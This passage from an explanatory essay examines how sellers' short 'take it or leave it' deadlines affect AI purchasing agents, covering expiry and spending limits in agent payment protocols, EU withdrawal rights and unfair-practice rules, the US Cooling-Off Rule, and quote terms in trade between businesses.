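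Sellers may try to get around the window by contacting buyers early. Central matching systems had this problem in Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield, where doctors and hospitals agreed up to 80% of jobs in advance and used the official procedure only to confirm them. Roth and Xing attribute this to the way those systems matched people, which often failed to pair a doctor and a hospital that preferred each other to the matches they were given. An agent marketplace could let buyers cancel any deal made before the window closes, as the gastroenterologists did. Sellers would then have little reason to rush buyers into early deals. But the marketplace can't enforce this rule on deals that agents make by email and pay for elsewhere.

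### Expiry and cancellation in agent protocols

Some payment software for agents can already hold a seller to its terms. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In its first version, a merchant signs a cart listing the items and the price, and the signature guarantees both until an expiry time written in the cart. If the agent returns from comparing other offers before then, the merchant can't raise the price on the assumption that the agent found nothing better. But the merchant chooses the expiry time, so it can sign a cart that lasts only 20 seconds.

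AP2 also lets a user sign instructions for an agent that will buy while the user is away. The instructions describe the purchase in ordinary language and have their own expiry time. The user can restrict the agent to certain merchants or products, and can require that purchases be refundable. Requiring refundability is especially useful against a deadline, because if the agent accepts quickly and makes a mistake, the purchase can still be refunded.

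The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, sets a hard limit on the payment. The agent's side issues a payment credential that works for one merchant and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. With a maximum of $9,300, a payment of $9,600 for the valves would fail even if the agent had accepted the offer. The limit doesn't help if the principal sets it too high or the harm comes from a penalty clause. An agent can cancel a checkout before completing the purchase, but afterwards it depends on the merchant's refund terms and the law.

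In January 2026, Google and Shopify announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers more of the shopping process. In the version released then, a checkout lasts six hours by default, but the merchant can set a shorter time. Six hours is ample for an agent, although an open checkout doesn't by itself guarantee that the price or stock will stay the same.

As first released, all three protocols let software record and check a deadline, but none sets a minimum length for it. The protocols could require signed carts to last at least two minutes, or delay the final charge by an hour so that the agent could cancel. Either would be a small technical change. Persuading merchants to adopt a protocol that removes a sales tactic would be harder, particularly if a rival protocol allows it.

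### What consumer law covers

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from seeking an immediate decision by falsely claiming that a product, or particular terms, will be available for only a very limited time. The directive lists this practice as always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the claim changed what an average consumer would do. A supplier of consumer goods would risk breaking the ban if its "20-second" offer were still available an hour later.

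The ban doesn't cover a deadline that the seller actually enforces. A regulator could still argue that a 20-second limit is unfair under the directive's general rules, but those rules depend on the effect on an average consumer. It's unclear how a court would apply them when only a program read the message and the principal may never have felt any pressure.

The EU's right of withdrawal is more useful once an agent has accepted an offer. A consumer who buys from a trader at a distance usually has 14 days from receiving goods, or from agreeing to a service, to cancel without giving a reason. The right depends on the contract between the trader and the consumer, so it should apply when an agent placed the order on the consumer's behalf. The trader refunds the price and standard delivery, and the buyer usually pays to return the goods. Since June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app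 have had to provide an online withdrawal function.

The right to cancel works much like reversible acceptance in Niederle and Roth's experiment. An agent can accept a coat at a "today only" price and keep comparing coats for two weeks. However, the right doesn't cover hotel rooms, transport or event tickets for particular dates, goods made to the buyer's specifications, or food that spoils quickly. Consumers can also lose it for downloads once they agree to immediate access. Many of these exceptions exist because a late cancellation would leave the seller with something it couldn't resell, which is also why sellers of such things set real deadlines. The right doesn't apply to purchases from private individuals, so it wouldn't cover most second-hand deals that agents negotiate for their users.

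The United States has a narrower rule, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule, which gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their homes or at temporary locations such as a hotel room or a fair. It excludes sales made entirely online, by post or by phone, so it doesn't help a person whose agent bought from a website. The Commission can act against a fake countdown as a deceptive practice, but that doesn't give the individual buyer a right to cancel. Under the electronic transactions law that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, so a principal can't get out of a purchase just by showing that nobody approved it.

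The European Commission plans to strengthen EU law with a Digital Fairness Act, aimed partly at manipulative design on websites and in apps. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text before it can bind any seller, so it does not protect people whose agents are buying in late 2026.

### Trade between businesses

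The firm buying valves gets almost none of these protections. EU law defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession, so the firm has no 14-day right of withdrawal and can't rely on the ban on false deadlines. A separate EU directive protects businesses from misleading advertising, but it has no equivalent list of banned practices and no general right to cancel.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code in the United States, a merchant that promises in a signed document to keep an offer for goods open must do so for the stated time, up to three months, even if the buyer paid nothing for the promise. A purchasing agent could therefore ask a supplier to sign a quote that stays open until noon the next day, and a supplier that signed couldn't withdraw it earlier. But the supplier can refuse, or sign a quote that stays open for only 20 seconds.

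A business that wants more time usually has to negotiate for it before a quote arrives. A standing agreement with its regular suppliers could require every quote to stay open for an hour and let either side cancel an order until production starts. The firm's lawyers can take their time settling those terms once, and the agent can reject any quote that doesn't meet them.
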